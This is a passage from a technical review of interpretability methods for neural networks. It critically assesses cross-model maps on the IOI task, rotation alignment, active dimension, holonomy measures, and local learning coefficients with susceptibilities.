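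The IOI results also have a different publication status from the rest. Schiffman's abstract on the website of ICML, a machine learning conference, includes the agreement experiment but doesn't mention IOI.

### Why this map succeeds where a general spectrum did not

The modes that Dhor and Chen extracted from GPT-2 small had less effect on the IOI task than principal components did. Several differences could explain why Schiffman's map did better.

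Schiffman's map has much less to describe than a map between whole layers, which has to account for everything that varies in ordinary text. It only has to predict how swapping the repeated name changes a few dozen numbers, and subtracting one partner prompt from the other cancels everything the two prompts share.

Schiffman's map also runs from the repeated name to the last token, so it includes the relevant step, the transfer by attention heads, which Dhor and Chen's matrix mostly leaves out.

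Finally, it doesn't depend on eigenvectors, which are very hard to estimate when a matrix is far from normal. In GPT-2 small, the map turns 14 numbers into 2, so it has no eigenvalues. If we change coordinates independently at each end, only the matrix's rank is guaranteed to stay the same. ACE's strongest result on a language model is therefore a recurring relationship between two subspaces rather than a spectral property, and researchers can compare that relationship across models only after aligning them.

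These differences occur together, so we can't yet say how much the causal selection contributes. A useful control would be to fit the same kind of map between principal components at the two tokens and check whether it predicts the swaps equally well.

### What recurrence across models can show

Applying a borrowed map takes three steps. One linear map translates the target model's first core into the source model's, the source's A predicts the second core, and another linear map translates that prediction back into the target model's. Schiffman learned these translations from ordinary activations on prompts run through both models.

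If both models represent which name is repeated, the translations will align those representations, and any A that passes the information on will look transferable. Shuffling the alignment reduced the result to about zero, which rules out a chance fit but doesn't rule out shared task information as the explanation. A stricter control would replace the source model with a list of the task's variables, such as the two names and which one is repeated. If that list also predicted 60% of the change, the source model would have added nothing to the prediction.

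Two results suggest that the models share more than the right answer. A map borrowed from another model removed 49% of the error that the best single direction left, compared with 69% for a model's own map. In the earlier cores at the last token, the strongest correlations between models averaged 0.65, 0.58 and 0.52 after Schiffman removed the effects of the task's variables and the sentence template. With shuffled prompts, they were 0.29, 0.25 and 0.23.

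Models can share representations without sharing steps, as with the two calculators. Every model that solves the IOI task must represent which name is repeated by the time it reaches the last token, however it computes this. Researchers could test whether recurring cores and maps reflect the task or the mechanism by training networks to do one task by two known methods and then extracting the cores. If the cores and maps matched across methods, their recurrence would be evidence about the task. If they matched only within each method, it would be evidence about the mechanism.

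### One computation in rotated coordinates

The cores in the Markov chain experiment may be nearly perpendicular because rotating the whole residual stream doesn't change a network's behaviour, so training from random starting weights has little tendency to favour one rotation over another. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) makes the stronger claim that independently trained transformers of the same design compute the same function up to such a rotation.

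McCann trained sparse autoencoders on one model and applied them to another with a different seed. In the inner layers, the reconstructions were usually worse than simply predicting the average activation. McCann then used one batch of text to find the rotation R that best aligns the two sets of activations:

R = argmin over rotations O of ‖A_N O − A_0‖

where A_N and A_0 hold the activations of the two models on the same text. After this rotation, the autoencoders explained 85% to 99% of the variance across nine seeds of Pythia-70m. In a two-layer model that checks brackets, they came within 2.5 percentage points of their performance on the original model. The eigenvalues of R were statistically indistinguishable from those of a random rotation.

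The restored reconstruction is weaker evidence that the features were lined up than it appears. McCann gave the bracket model's autoencoders random noise with the same mean and covariance as real activations, and they explained 94% to 98% of the noise's variance. A rotation that lined up only the directions of greatest variance might therefore allow almost as good a reconstruction as one that lined up the features.

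Comparing when features are active is a stricter test. In Pythia-70m, the rotation raised the average correlation between a feature's activity in two seeds from at most 0.08 to between 0.25 and 0.44. This is a large improvement, but much of each feature's behaviour remains unexplained.

The test closest to mechanism used the bracket model. McCann ablated each of ten components in one seed, measured the change in loss, and used these changes to predict the effects of the same ablations in an aligned copy of another seed. The correlations were between 0.52 and 0.69, far below the standard of 0.99 that McCann had set in advance. The models gave nearly identical outputs, so models that compute the same function still seem to rely on their components differently.

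Another of McCann's findings is hard to reconcile with a random rotation. Autoencoders trained separately on different Pythia seeds had feature directions that matched with an average cosine similarity above 0.9, before any rotation. With about 4,000 unrelated directions in 512 dimensions, we would expect the best match to be below 0.2. But the autoencoders may have started from the same random values and barely changed many directions, in which case we could learn nothing about the models from the matches.

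A pure rotation would also leave the eigenvalues of a layer's fitted map unchanged. Dhor and Chen found that these eigenvalues differ between Pythia seeds, which is evidence against a pure rotation unless the differences come only from the choice of functions.

McCann found that steering vectors from one Pythia seed had the wrong effect when added unchanged to another seed, and predicts that rotating them first would fix this. Steering with rotated vectors could help settle the matter, but the reported experiments use only unrotated ones.

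## Local geometry and the separation of programs with the same outputs

A quantity that depends only on a network's input-output function can't show which of several programs with the same outputs the network runs. To explain a mechanism, an invariant therefore has to distinguish at least some of these programs from each other.

A useful invariant should take the same value on reparameterised copies of one program and different values on different programs. The norm of W_Q fails the first requirement, because it differs between the two versions of the toy head in the first section, which compute the same attention scores with the same products. A list of irreps fails the second, because Clock and Pizza networks can use the same irreps.

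Quantities from local geometry could meet both requirements. They describe how the outputs respond to small changes in the implementation, or how a network's internal maps fit together, and the function alone doesn't determine either.

### Counting the ways predictions can change

*Same Function, Different Mechanism* (Lžičař, 2026) compares two systems that do modular addition with identical confidence in every answer. One stores a separate list of scores for each pair (a, b). The other uses a single list for all pairs and reads the score of answer y from position y − a − b.

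The two programs differ in how their scores can change. Modulo 3, the pairs (1, 1) and (0, 2) both have the answer 2. If we change the shared list to slightly raise the score of the answer one above the right one, the score of 0 rises for both pairs, and the other seven pairs change in the same way. In the lookup table, we can raise the score of 0 for (1, 1) alone.

Lžičař counts the independent ways in which the predictions can change and calls this number the active dimension. The calculation has five steps:

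1. List all the inputs and fix the predicted probabilities. Every answer must have a probability above zero, so the right answer gets a moderately higher logit than the others.
2. Choose which parts of the implementation may change, and collect the changes in a vector u, where u = 0 means no change. Lžičař calls this choice an implementation chart.
3. Compute the Jacobian J of the logits with respect to u. Ignore any change that adds the same amount to all of an input's logits, since softmax cancels it.
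4. Weight these responses by the predicted probabilities and the frequency of each input. For small u, the KL divergence between the old and new predictions is then

K(u) ≈ ½ uᵀ (Jᵀ F J) u

5. Count the nonzero eigenvalues of JᵀFJ.

The matrix F has a block μ(x)(diag(q_x) − q_x q_xᵀ) for each input x, where μ(x) is the frequency of x and q_x is the vector of predicted probabilities for x. JᵀFJ describes the curvature of K, which is how quickly the predictions move away from the original ones.

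For addition modulo p, the lookup table has p² input pairs with p − 1 meaningful score differences each, so its active dimension is p²(p − 1), while the shared rule's is only p − 1. For p = 3, the dimensions are 18 and 2.

Lžičař also proves a formula for any rule that a group of symmetries makes the system share:

active dimension = (orbits of input-output pairs) − (orbits of inputs)

An orbit is a set of items that the symmetries map to one another. Modulo 3, the 27 combinations of a, b and y form three orbits, one for each value of y − a − b. The nine input pairs form a single orbit, so the active dimension is 3 − 1 = 2.

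Smooth, invertible changes of the coordinates u can change the curvature but not the active dimension. If K = u² and u = 10v, then K = 100v². The curvature is a hundred times as large, but there is still one active direction. Adding parameters that do nothing, or replacing u with a sum u1 + u2, doesn't change the number of active directions either.

Neither the outputs nor the network determines the active dimension. Lžičař shows that for any fixed predictions and any subspace of logit changes, some chart has those predictions and an active dimension equal to the subspace's dimension. If we start from the shared rule and allow changes to the score of any answer for any pair, the active dimension increases from p − 1 to p²(p − 1). A researcher therefore has to justify the choice of chart with other evidence, such as the network's architecture or an intervention.

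### The count in trained networks

Lžičař trained ordinary networks with two hidden layers on every pair of numbers modulo 5, 7 and 11, along with networks whose architecture forces them to use the shared rule. All of them reached 100% accuracy.

| Modulus | Ordinary network, all weights free | Ordinary network, shared changes only | Shared architecture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 100 | 4 | 4 |
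| 7 | 294 | 6 | 6 |
| 11 | 1,210 | 10 | 10 |

These values match the predictions exactly for every random seed. But untrained networks gave the same values for moduli 5 and 7, the only two Lžičař checked. The ordinary network has enough free weights to change every prediction independently, whatever algorithm it runs. The numbers in the third column are small because Lžičař projected the changes onto a subspace of that size. The experiment shows that researchers can measure the active dimension of a trained network, but not that the network learned to share anything.

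A slight departure from sharing can also make many zero eigenvalues nonzero and so change the exact count. Lžičař therefore recommends looking for a sharp drop in eigenvalue size. When a small correction broke the symmetry of a shared network for addition modulo 7, the sixth eigenvalue was 0.15 and the seventh was 0.000014, so the six shared directions could still be distinguished. Such a drop doesn't prove that the large eigenvalues belong to the shared rule, since another mechanism could also have six dominant directions.

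### Two compiled programs that detect "ab"

A harder test uses two programs that Tracr compiled into transformers with known weights. Both detect whether the previous token is a and the current token is b. The direct program uses one joint rule, while the decomposed program computes "previous is a" and "current is b" separately, then combines them. The two programs give the same output at all 98 positions in the 30 possible sequences of one to four tokens made from a and b.

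Lžičař chose four intermediate results, one in the direct program and three in the decomposed one. The compiler represents each result with a known pair of directions in the residual stream. The test asks whether these directions explain an intervention better than other pairs do:

1. Ablate the compiler's pair and record how the logits change. This changes the output at 17 of the 98 positions.
2. Take a candidate pair of directions, u1 and u2, and allow the strength of the activation along each one to vary separately:

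h → h + α1(h·u1)u1 + α2(h·u2)u2

3. Compute how the logits respond to small changes in α1 and α2.
4. Choose the values of α1 and α2 that best reproduce the recorded change on three-quarters of the sequences, and measure the error on the rest.

An error of 0 means a perfect match, and predicting no change at all would give an error of 1. Lžičař compared the compiler's pair with every other pair of directions that the compiler had named and with 500 random pairs:

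| Intermediate result | Program | Best random pair | Median random pair | Best other named pair | Compiler's pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Previous token | direct | 0.057 | 0.601 | 0.691 | 0 |
| Previous token | decomposed | 0.030 | 0.606 | 0.691 | 0 |
| Previous is a | decomposed | 0.009 | 0.586 | 0.691 | 0 |
| Current is b | decomposed | 0.058 | 0.674 | 0.674 | 0 |

The compiler's pair had the lowest error every time, with no error beyond rounding. This was nearly guaranteed, because the recorded change came from ablating those same two directions. The failure of the other named pairs is more informative. The random pairs are less reassuring, since in one case 500 guesses were enough to find a pair with an error below 1%, which a researcher without the compiler's answer could easily accept.

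The test also doesn't identify which of the two programs is running, though the programs seem designed for that question. It finds the right directions inside each program, but every reported comparison is between directions within one program. The active dimension doesn't distinguish the programs either, because it is 2 in all four of the compiler's charts.

Researchers could ablate "previous is a" in the decomposed program and check whether any of the direct program's charts can reproduce the effect. This comparison is possible because the charts describe changes in logits and the two programs have the same 98 output positions. If a chart could reproduce the effect, the geometry would fail to distinguish the programs on that intervention.

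### How a wider family of candidates hides the answer

Lžičař repeated the comparison with four adjustable numbers per candidate instead of two. Each candidate could still strengthen or weaken its two directions, but it could also read from one direction and write to the other.

In three of the four tasks, at least 99.8% of the random pairs then did as well as the compiler's pair. Only "current is b" still stood out; its best random pair had an error of about 0.006. With the narrower family, all 500 random pairs also tied with the compiler's pair when Lžičař applied the test to the programs' final outputs instead of their intermediate results.

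Whether the test can identify the right directions depends on which changes the researcher allows. Sutter and colleagues found a similar problem with interchange interventions, where a sufficiently flexible map can align any network with any algorithm. Their maps were nonlinear, but here two extra numbers in a linear family were enough to cause it. A researcher who reports that a candidate fits should also report how many wrong candidates fit when given the same freedom.

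### Carrying a vector round a loop

Holonomy measures how much a vector changes when we carry it round a closed loop. Suppose we carry an arrow from the North Pole to the equator, a quarter of the way round the equator and back to the pole, without turning it relative to the surface. It comes back pointing 90° away from its original direction, whereas on a flat surface it would come back unchanged. *Foundations of Riemannian Geometry for Riemannian Optimization* (2026) uses a loop like this to illustrate curvature, because the angle is proportional to the curvature the loop encloses.

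In a network, the local maps between nearby activations take the place of the surface. Suppose there are three places, A, B and C, each with its own coordinates for a plane, and these maps between them:

| Step | Rotation | After turning B's coordinates by 40° |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A to B | 30° | 70° |
| B to C | 50° | 10° |
| C to A | −60° | −60° |
| Whole loop | 20° | 20° |

When carried around the loop, the vector (1, 0) returns to A as (0.94, 0.34), a rotation of 20°. Rotating the coordinates at B changes two of the three maps but not this total rotation. The total rotation is therefore an invariant, while the individual maps depend partly on the choice of coordinates.

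In more dimensions, the holonomy is the product H of the maps around the loop, and the order of multiplication matters. If we change the coordinates at the starting point by a matrix g, H becomes gHg⁻¹, which has the same eigenvalues and trace. *Attention as Lattice Gauge Theory* (Sarkar, Mukherjee and Sato, 2026) uses holonomy to design attention layers and calls the trace a Wilson loop, a term from physics. In the example, the trace is 2 cos 20° ≈ 1.88, compared with 2 for a loop that returns every vector unchanged.

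Holonomy comes from internal maps, so it could differ between two programs with the same outputs. The next two methods use different loops and maps, so a result for one doesn't carry over to the other.

### Loops over positions and layers

Chang and Chang (2025), in *Inverse-Free Wilson Loops for Transformers*, arrange a transformer's activations in a grid, with token positions along one side and layers along the other. Attention carries information between positions, and each layer carries it upwards. Chang and Chang compare two routes to the same point rather than going all the way round a loop. A full loop would require running some of these steps backwards, which is generally impossible because different inputs can give the same result.

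Both routes start at position j in layer l and end at position i in layer l + 1. One goes across and then up, and the other goes up and then across:

κ² = average over v of ‖T_up(i, l) T_across(l) v − T_across(l+1) T_up(j, l) v‖²

Here v is a random vector of plus and minus ones. Each T is a matrix of derivatives that describes how a small change at one point in the grid affects the next point. If the two routes always agree, κ is 0.

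The value of κ stays the same when we rotate the coordinates of the activations. Unlike the trace of a closed loop, it can change when we stretch them. For example, doubling every coordinate at the endpoint doubles κ.

Chang and Chang want to use κ to predict when a model will change its answer after a harmless edit, such as renaming a variable in a program. They also want to use it, with a related measure, to decide when engineers can safely reorder operations. But they say that the October 2025 paper "reports no measured results". Its graphs are illustrations. The planned experiments include controls with untrained networks and shuffled values. The paper doesn't compare κ with a known circuit.

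A high κ may also fail to identify a mechanism. Chang and Chang point out that residual connections keep the upward maps close to the identity. If we treat those maps as exactly the identity, κ measures only how much the attention map from j to i differs between two neighbouring layers. An induction head that attends to j in one layer, with no similar head in the next, would produce a high κ, but so would any other head that appears in only one of the layers.

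### Loops in input space

Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Gauge-Invariant Representation Holonomy*, move the input instead. They take an image, change it slightly in a series of steps that ends at the original, and follow the features in one layer. At each step, they look for the rotation that best lines up the features near one image with those near the next. They then multiply the rotations and compute

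h = ‖H − I‖ / (2√p)

where p is the number of features. The scale runs from 0 to 1, and the 20° loop above would score 0.17.

They first whiten the features, which gives every direction the same variance. They prove that h then stays the same under any invertible linear change of the features, and that h is zero for a linear layer. In most of the experiments, though, they only standardise each feature separately, which is a weaker correction.

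Their main application is robustness to adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image that make a classifier fail. They trained image classifiers in four ways, with five random seeds each:

| Training method | h | Accuracy on normal images | Accuracy under a one-step attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 3.46 × 10⁻⁷ | 82.4% | 36.5% |
| Softened labels | 3.04 × 10⁻⁷ | 81.3% | 34.8% |
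| Blended images | 3.19 × 10⁻⁷ | 74.1% | 22.5% |
| Adversarial | 4.74 × 10⁻⁷ | 12.2% | 67.9% |

Across the 20 networks, h correlated with accuracy under attack at about 0.81. Most of this correlation came from the adversarially trained networks, which were barely better than guessing among the ten classes on normal images. They did much better under attack, perhaps because they had learned to read the right label from the attack. Across the averages for the other three methods, the correlation was only about 0.27. When Sevetlidis and Pavlidis controlled for accuracy on normal images, the correlation across all 20 networks fell to between 0.22 and 0.28, depending on the attack, and the effect of h was not statistically significant.

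The algorithm has a more basic problem. To find the rotation for each step, it should compare two sets of features, X for the starting image and Y for the next one. But the published algorithm sets X = Y, using the same neighbours and the same centre for both. It then takes the singular value decomposition

XᵀX = UΣVᵀ

and uses R = UVᵀ as the rotation. Because XᵀX is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, U and V are the same (as long as no eigenvalue is zero), so R is the identity. Every loop in every network should then have zero holonomy, apart from rounding errors. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis use this argument to prove that linear layers have zero holonomy, but it doesn't depend on the layer being linear.

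The reported values fit this explanation. Computers often store numbers with a relative precision of about 10⁻⁷, close to the size of h in the table. An exact self-loop, which repeats one image at every step, gave 3.08 × 10⁻⁷, and a network without nonlinearities gave 3.32 × 10⁻⁷, though the paper's main text gives much lower values for similar controls. Using 24 steps instead of 6 raised h from 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁷, as expected if rounding errors build up. When Sevetlidis and Pavlidis chose separate neighbours for the two images, h rose to 0.22, but they reject this version because it is unstable for small loops.

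They report no comparison with a known circuit. The closest test uses two small networks that recognize handwritten digits. One responds nearly the same way wherever the digit is, and the other has padding and pooling steps that break this symmetry. As the digit moved one pixel at a time around a square, h was 8.4 × 10⁻⁷ in the first network and 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ in the second.

That is a large difference in the expected direction, but it doesn't show that the method works, because rounding errors can also grow when some feature directions hardly vary. Even with a corrected algorithm, the comparison would concern a known symmetry in two different architectures, not two programs with the same outputs.

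### Other loops in language models

*A Gauge Theory of Superposition* (Javidnia, 2026) groups a language model's activations into clusters of similar contexts and forms loops between neighbouring clusters. The size of the holonomy doesn't change if we rotate the coordinates separately in each cluster. Javidnia proves that some choice of coordinates turns most of the maps between clusters into the identity, which leaves each loop's holonomy in a single remaining map. In the example above, turning B's coordinates by −30° and C's by −80° makes the first two rotations 0° and the third 20°. If the holonomy is nonzero, no choice of coordinates makes every map the identity, which Javidnia interprets as an obstacle to describing a layer with one list of features for all contexts.

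Grant and Wang (2026), in *Gluing Local Contexts into Global Meaning*, measured holonomy around rings of paraphrases, that is, the change in a representation carried from one paraphrase to the next and back to the first. If a model represented a fact consistently, we might expect this change to be smaller than for a loop through unrelated sentences. In the models they tested, the holonomy did not differ significantly from its value with shuffled paraphrases (p between 0.10 and 0.33).

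They had more success with a grid of sentences and layers. For each square in the grid, they tested whether switching to a paraphrase and then moving up a layer gives the same result as moving up first and then switching. From the squares where the two results differed, they calculated one number for each of six models. With two layers, this number had a rank correlation of 0.90 with how easily a model lost facts when they added a random vector to its activations.

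However, the correlation depends on the choice of two layers. When they use 16 layers, Grant and Wang report values for five of the models, and the rank correlation falls to 0.6. Qwen-2.5-7B, one of the three sturdiest models, has the highest value of the five.

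## The local learning coefficient as a test of internal structure

Lžičař's active dimension comes from the curvature of the predictions, so it misses weight changes that have no effect when small but matter when larger. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models, accounts for such changes. Roughly, a model is singular if some changes to its weights leave its function the same, as happens in neural networks. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) adapts the theory's central quantity so that researchers can measure it for a single trained network.

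### How fast the volume shrinks

Suppose training has reached a minimum w* of the loss L. Let V(ε) be the volume of the nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, c is a positive constant, and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. If m is 1, the logarithm disappears, and halving ε divides the volume by 2^λ. A low λ means the volume shrinks slowly, so many nearby settings do almost as well as w*. Such a minimum is called degenerate.

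With two weights, the volume is an area. If L = w1² + w2², the settings with loss below ε form a disc of radius √ε and area πε, so λ = 1. If L = w1²w2², the loss is zero whenever either weight is zero, so the settings with loss below ε form a cross around the two axes. Inside the square from −1 to 1, the area of the cross is √ε(4 + 2 log(1/ε)), so λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

| ε | Area for w1² + w2² | Area for w1²w2² |
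| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.0314 | 1.32 |
| 0.0001 | 0.000314 | 0.224 |

Making ε a hundred times smaller divides the disc's area by 100 but the cross's by only about 6.

At the centre of the cross, every second derivative is zero, so counting curved directions would give 0, even though changing both weights raises the loss. When the loss is quadratic in r directions and flat in the others, λ is r/2. The loss L = w1², with w2 free to vary, therefore also has λ = 1/2, although its low-loss region is a strip instead of a cross.

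The coefficient matters for learning because it sets the price of a complicated solution. In Bayesian learning, which weighs all settings of the weights by how well they fit n examples, the region around w* competes with other regions on the quantity

n L_n(w*) + λ log n

where L_n is the average loss on the examples and lower is better. Suppose one solution has a loss 0.01 lower than another but a λ that is higher by 2. With 1,000 examples, it gains 10 and pays 13.8, so the simpler solution wins. With 10,000 examples, it gains 100 and pays only 18.4. This is a reason to expect λ to change when a network acquires new structure. Lau and colleagues note that the argument is rigorous only for Bayesian learning, though they suspect that it also applies to ordinary training.

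### What changes the coefficient and what does not

A smooth, invertible change of coordinates stretches or squeezes small volumes. Near w*, the stretching factor stays between two positive constants, c1 and c2, so

c1 V(ε) ≤ V_new(ε) ≤ c2 V(ε)

A constant factor changes the volume but not the exponent, so λ stays the same. For example, writing w1 as 10v1 makes the disc's area ten times smaller at every ε, but halving ε still halves the area.

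The coefficient does depend on the data and on how the architecture turns weights into functions. Lau and colleagues give the example of a model with one weight,

f(x) = w⁸ f1(x) + (1 − w⁸) f2(x)

where f1 copies its input and f2 is a random lookup table. At w = 1, where the model copies, λ is 1/2. At w = 0, where it uses the lookup table, λ is 1/16. A low λ therefore means that a solution is easy to specify for this particular model, which need not make it a simple algorithm.

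Networks with the same outputs can also have different coefficients. Consider a network y = W2W1x, where both matrices are 2 × 2 and the task is to output zero for every input. Here are three perfect solutions, with λ for the whole network and for each layer when we hold the other fixed:

| Network | W1 | W2 | λ, all weights | λ, first layer | λ, second layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
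| A | identity | zero | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| B | zero | identity | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| C | diag(1, 0) | diag(0, 1) | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |

In A, small changes to W1 make no difference while W2 is zero, because the second layer blocks the signal. All four entries of W2 matter, so λ is 4/2. In C, the first layer passes on only the first number and the second layer uses only the second, which leaves three independent ways to raise the loss.

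So λ distinguishes C from A, even though their outputs are identical. But λ is the same for A and B, which block the signal in different layers, so we can't identify a network's mechanism from its overall λ alone. The separate values for each layer do distinguish A from B.

*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024; not the Wang who studied the IOI circuit) introduced such separate values. The weight-refined coefficient lets only one component's weights vary. The data-refined coefficient uses the loss on a different kind of data, and researchers can combine the two.

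The data can distinguish solutions that the weights alone do not. Swapping the two matrices in C leaves all three values in the table unchanged. But if the second number of every input is zero, the second layer's coefficient is 1 in C and 0 in the swapped version, because after the swap no signal reaches that layer.

### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

Nobody can directly compute a volume in a space with millions of dimensions. Lau and colleagues instead take a random walk around w* and measure how far the loss rises on average:

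estimate of λ = nβ × (average of L_n(w) − L_n(w*))

The walk should visit each setting w with a probability proportional to

exp(−nβ L_n(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²)

Here β is 1/log n, and γ controls how strongly the walk is pulled back towards w*. For L = w1² + w2² and a negligible γ, the average rise in the loss is 1/(nβ), so the estimate is 1, the correct value. Lau and colleagues generate the walk with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Each step moves the weights slightly downhill on the loss computed from a small batch of data, pulls them towards w*, and adds random noise.

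*Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) explains that γ should be small enough to let the walk explore the minimum but large enough to keep it from reaching neighbouring ones. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) calls the pull that γ controls ad hoc and proposes another measure of local volume that avoids it.

The pull also keeps the estimate from being exactly invariant, because rescaling weights changes the distances between them. Lau and colleagues report an experiment that confirms invariance under rescaling, and in their main tests γ is tiny compared with nβ. But two later studies, both with nβ = 30, used very different values of γ. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) used 0.01, while Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, used 300. At γ = 300, a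 direction with loss w² contributes 30/(60 + 300), or about 0.08, instead of 0.5. If we write w as 10v, the same direction contributes 0.48. The theorem about λ therefore doesn't guarantee that estimates with these settings will stay the same under a harmless rescaling.

### Tests where the true value is known

Researchers can check estimates of λ on deep linear networks, which multiply their input by one matrix after another. For these networks, a formula that Aoyagi published in 2024 gives the lowest λ among all the solutions to a task. Lau and colleagues compared their estimates with this formula for networks with about 1,000 to 100 million weights. The two agreed closely, whether the estimates started from a known solution or from one that training had found.

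Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, point out a weakness in this comparison. The formula gives only a lower bound on λ for a randomly generated solution. In the example above, it would give 1.5 even for network A, whose true value is 2. They therefore tested five sampling methods on solutions they had constructed so that they could compute λ exactly. Some of these solutions had the lowest possible λ, and others were less degenerate.

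Every method had some step size at which its average error was close to zero, but for SGLD a significant fraction of the runs diverged at those step sizes. SGLD also consistently underestimated λ for the most degenerate solutions. The variant RMSPropSGLD, which adapts the step size to each weight, was accurate over a wider range of settings and put the networks in the right order more reliably. However, it overestimated λ for the less degenerate solutions.

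Choosing the step size is difficult when the true coefficient is unknown. Lau and colleagues warn that steps that are too small cause underestimates, because the walk doesn't get far enough, while steps that are too large cause overestimates or numerical failure. Hitchcock and Hoogland found that when the step size is too large, RMSPropSGLD fails conspicuously, whereas SGLD can return a plausible but wrong number. Of the two samplers, only RMSPropSGLD produced consistent estimates for an attention head in a small language model over the course of training.

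No theorem explains why this works. Existing guarantees for SGLD generally assume that the gradient grows no faster than linearly as the weights grow, but the loss of a deep linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, so its gradient can grow faster than that when N is at least 2. Deep linear networks are also only one kind of degenerate model, so a method that succeeds on them could still fail on a transformer.

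In networks where the true local learning coefficient, λ, is unknown, researchers mostly compare estimates with one another. Lau and colleagues trained image classifiers with different learning rates, batch sizes and momentum. Most reached a training loss of zero, but the settings that gave higher test accuracy also gave lower estimates of λ. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes λ as a measure of effective local complexity, which fits this result. Testing whether λ also provides information about mechanism requires a comparison with known circuits.

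### Attention heads in a two-layer transformer

At many points during training, Wang and colleagues estimated the weight-refined coefficient of each attention head in a two-layer attention-only transformer with eight heads per layer. They also classified the heads independently. They identified previous-token and current-token heads by where they attend, and induction heads with Elhage and colleagues' method. They called the rest multigram heads because ablating them mostly harms the prediction of multigrams, which are common token sequences that may contain gaps.

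A standard clustering algorithm grouped the heads by their coefficient curves over training, and the groups matched these types. In the second layer, heads with simple algorithms, such as induction, had lower coefficients than heads that had memorised more multigrams. We would expect this if the coefficient measures how much information it takes to specify a head.

The final values alone were less informative, and Wang and colleagues say they could not have clustered the heads confidently without the whole curves. So the match with known heads is evidence that different types of head develop differently, but not that a single number identifies a head's type. The estimates made during training also need some caution, because the definition assumes the network is at a minimum, which is unlikely before training ends.

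Data refinement distinguished the two induction heads. Their final weight-refined coefficients were nearly identical, but when Wang and colleagues measured the loss on computer code, one head's coefficient was much higher. They therefore predicted that this head specialises in patterns common in code. When they ablated each head and looked at the tokens whose predictions worsened most, the examples for that head involved more punctuation and special characters. This supports the prediction, although it relies on selected examples.

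They also used the coefficients to look for a circuit that nobody had described. They measured the coefficients on text that contained only simple multigrams, generated by a one-layer transformer. Late in training, the coefficients of the first layer's multigram heads fell, which suggested that these heads were switching from simple multigrams to supporting heads in the second layer.

To test this, Wang and colleagues chose a second-layer head that helps to match brackets and replaced only its input from the first layer's multigram heads with average activations. On nested brackets, this began to raise the loss at the predicted point in training. On brackets that weren't nested, the effect was small by the end of training. This is good evidence for a connection between the heads, and the coefficients helped to find it. But it was the intervention that tested the connection directly, and the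 coefficients alone don't reveal what information passes between the heads.

### Susceptibilities

Baker and colleagues replace the single number for each head with a list of responses to different data. For example, adding a little more code to the training data slightly changes which weights fit well and how much the loss rises on average when we vary one head's weights. The susceptibility is the rate at which this average rise changes as we add code, divided by nβ. It is closely related to the rate at which the head's refined coefficient changes with the data.

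Nobody has to retrain the model to measure this. Baker and colleagues prove that random changes to the weights under the original data provide the same information. For a single token, the susceptibility is

χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

where φ is the rise in the overall loss when only the head's weights vary, ℓ is the loss on that token, and Cov is the covariance over the random walk. They then subtract each head's average across tokens. A negative result means that changes to the head that harm the model overall also tend to make this token less likely, so the head seems to help predict it. A positive result means that such changes make the token more likely, so the head seems to suppress it.

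The values depend on both the token and its context. In scientific papers, one head had positive values for "to" as an ordinary word but negative values for "to" inside math typesetting commands, a difference that a single coefficient would not show.

Baker and colleagues computed susceptibilities for a two-layer transformer with 3 million parameters, using 20,000 tokens from each of several types of text. They applied principal component analysis to each layer's table of tokens and heads. The first component was nearly the same for all heads and seemed to reflect the division of text into words. In the second, the heads of the known induction circuit had positive weights and all other heads had negative ones. The tokens that stood out at one end of this second component were mostly repeated patterns, and those at the other end were mostly word endings.

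The second component must have mixed signs because it is perpendicular to the nearly uniform first component. But the circuit contains three of the eight heads in the first layer, which can be chosen in 56 ways, and two of the eight in the second, which can be chosen in 28 ways. The same match appeared in all four training runs, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

However, the component that matches the circuit explains only 1.83% of the variance in the first layer and 0.39% in the second, compared with 95.34% and 99.14% for the first component. A researcher who did not already know the circuit would have to decide which of the small components to trust. The third component, which Baker and colleagues associate with matching brackets, corresponds less clearly to heads that earlier ablations had identified. The method also groups the heads of the induction circuit without showing how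 they work together. A previous-token head and an induction head both have positive weights, though the previous-token head prepares the information that the induction head uses.

A comparison with ablation did not support the interpretation of individual susceptibility values. If a head helps predict a token, removing it should increase the loss on that token, so the susceptibility should correlate negatively with the increase. Baker and colleagues found a negligible correlation for two heads on two types of text. They take this as evidence that susceptibilities contain new information. They may be right, since zero ablation removes a head entirely while the random walk changes it only slightly. But the new information could be about something other than the head's role in the prediction. Neither head belongs to the induction circuit, so the same test on the induction heads would be more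 informative.

### Larger models

The method requires a separate random walk for each head, which makes it expensive but possible to use on larger models. Baker and colleagues estimate that covering every attention head at one point in training would cost about $2,000 for Pythia 410M and $5,000 for Pythia 1.4B. They don't expect principal component analysis to be enough to find the interesting structure in such models.

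*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) grouped tokens by their susceptibilities in Pythia-14M and found 510 clusters. It then tested whether tokens in the same cluster also had similar susceptibilities in larger models, using conductance, which is roughly the share of a cluster's links to neighbouring tokens that lead outside the cluster. Random groups of tokens had a conductance of about 1. The clusters had significantly lower conductance in every larger model tested, from 31 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

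Clustering the larger models directly produced only 241 to 358 clusters. The paper suggests that sampling is harder and distances are noisier in higher dimensions, so the lower number may not mean these models contain less structure.

The paper interprets the recurring clusters as structure in the data that larger models also learn to respond to. This claim concerns which tokens the models treat alike, and two models could treat the same tokens alike while using different circuits. To connect a cluster with a mechanism, researchers could ablate the heads that respond most strongly to its tokens and check whether predictions worsen more for those tokens than for others.
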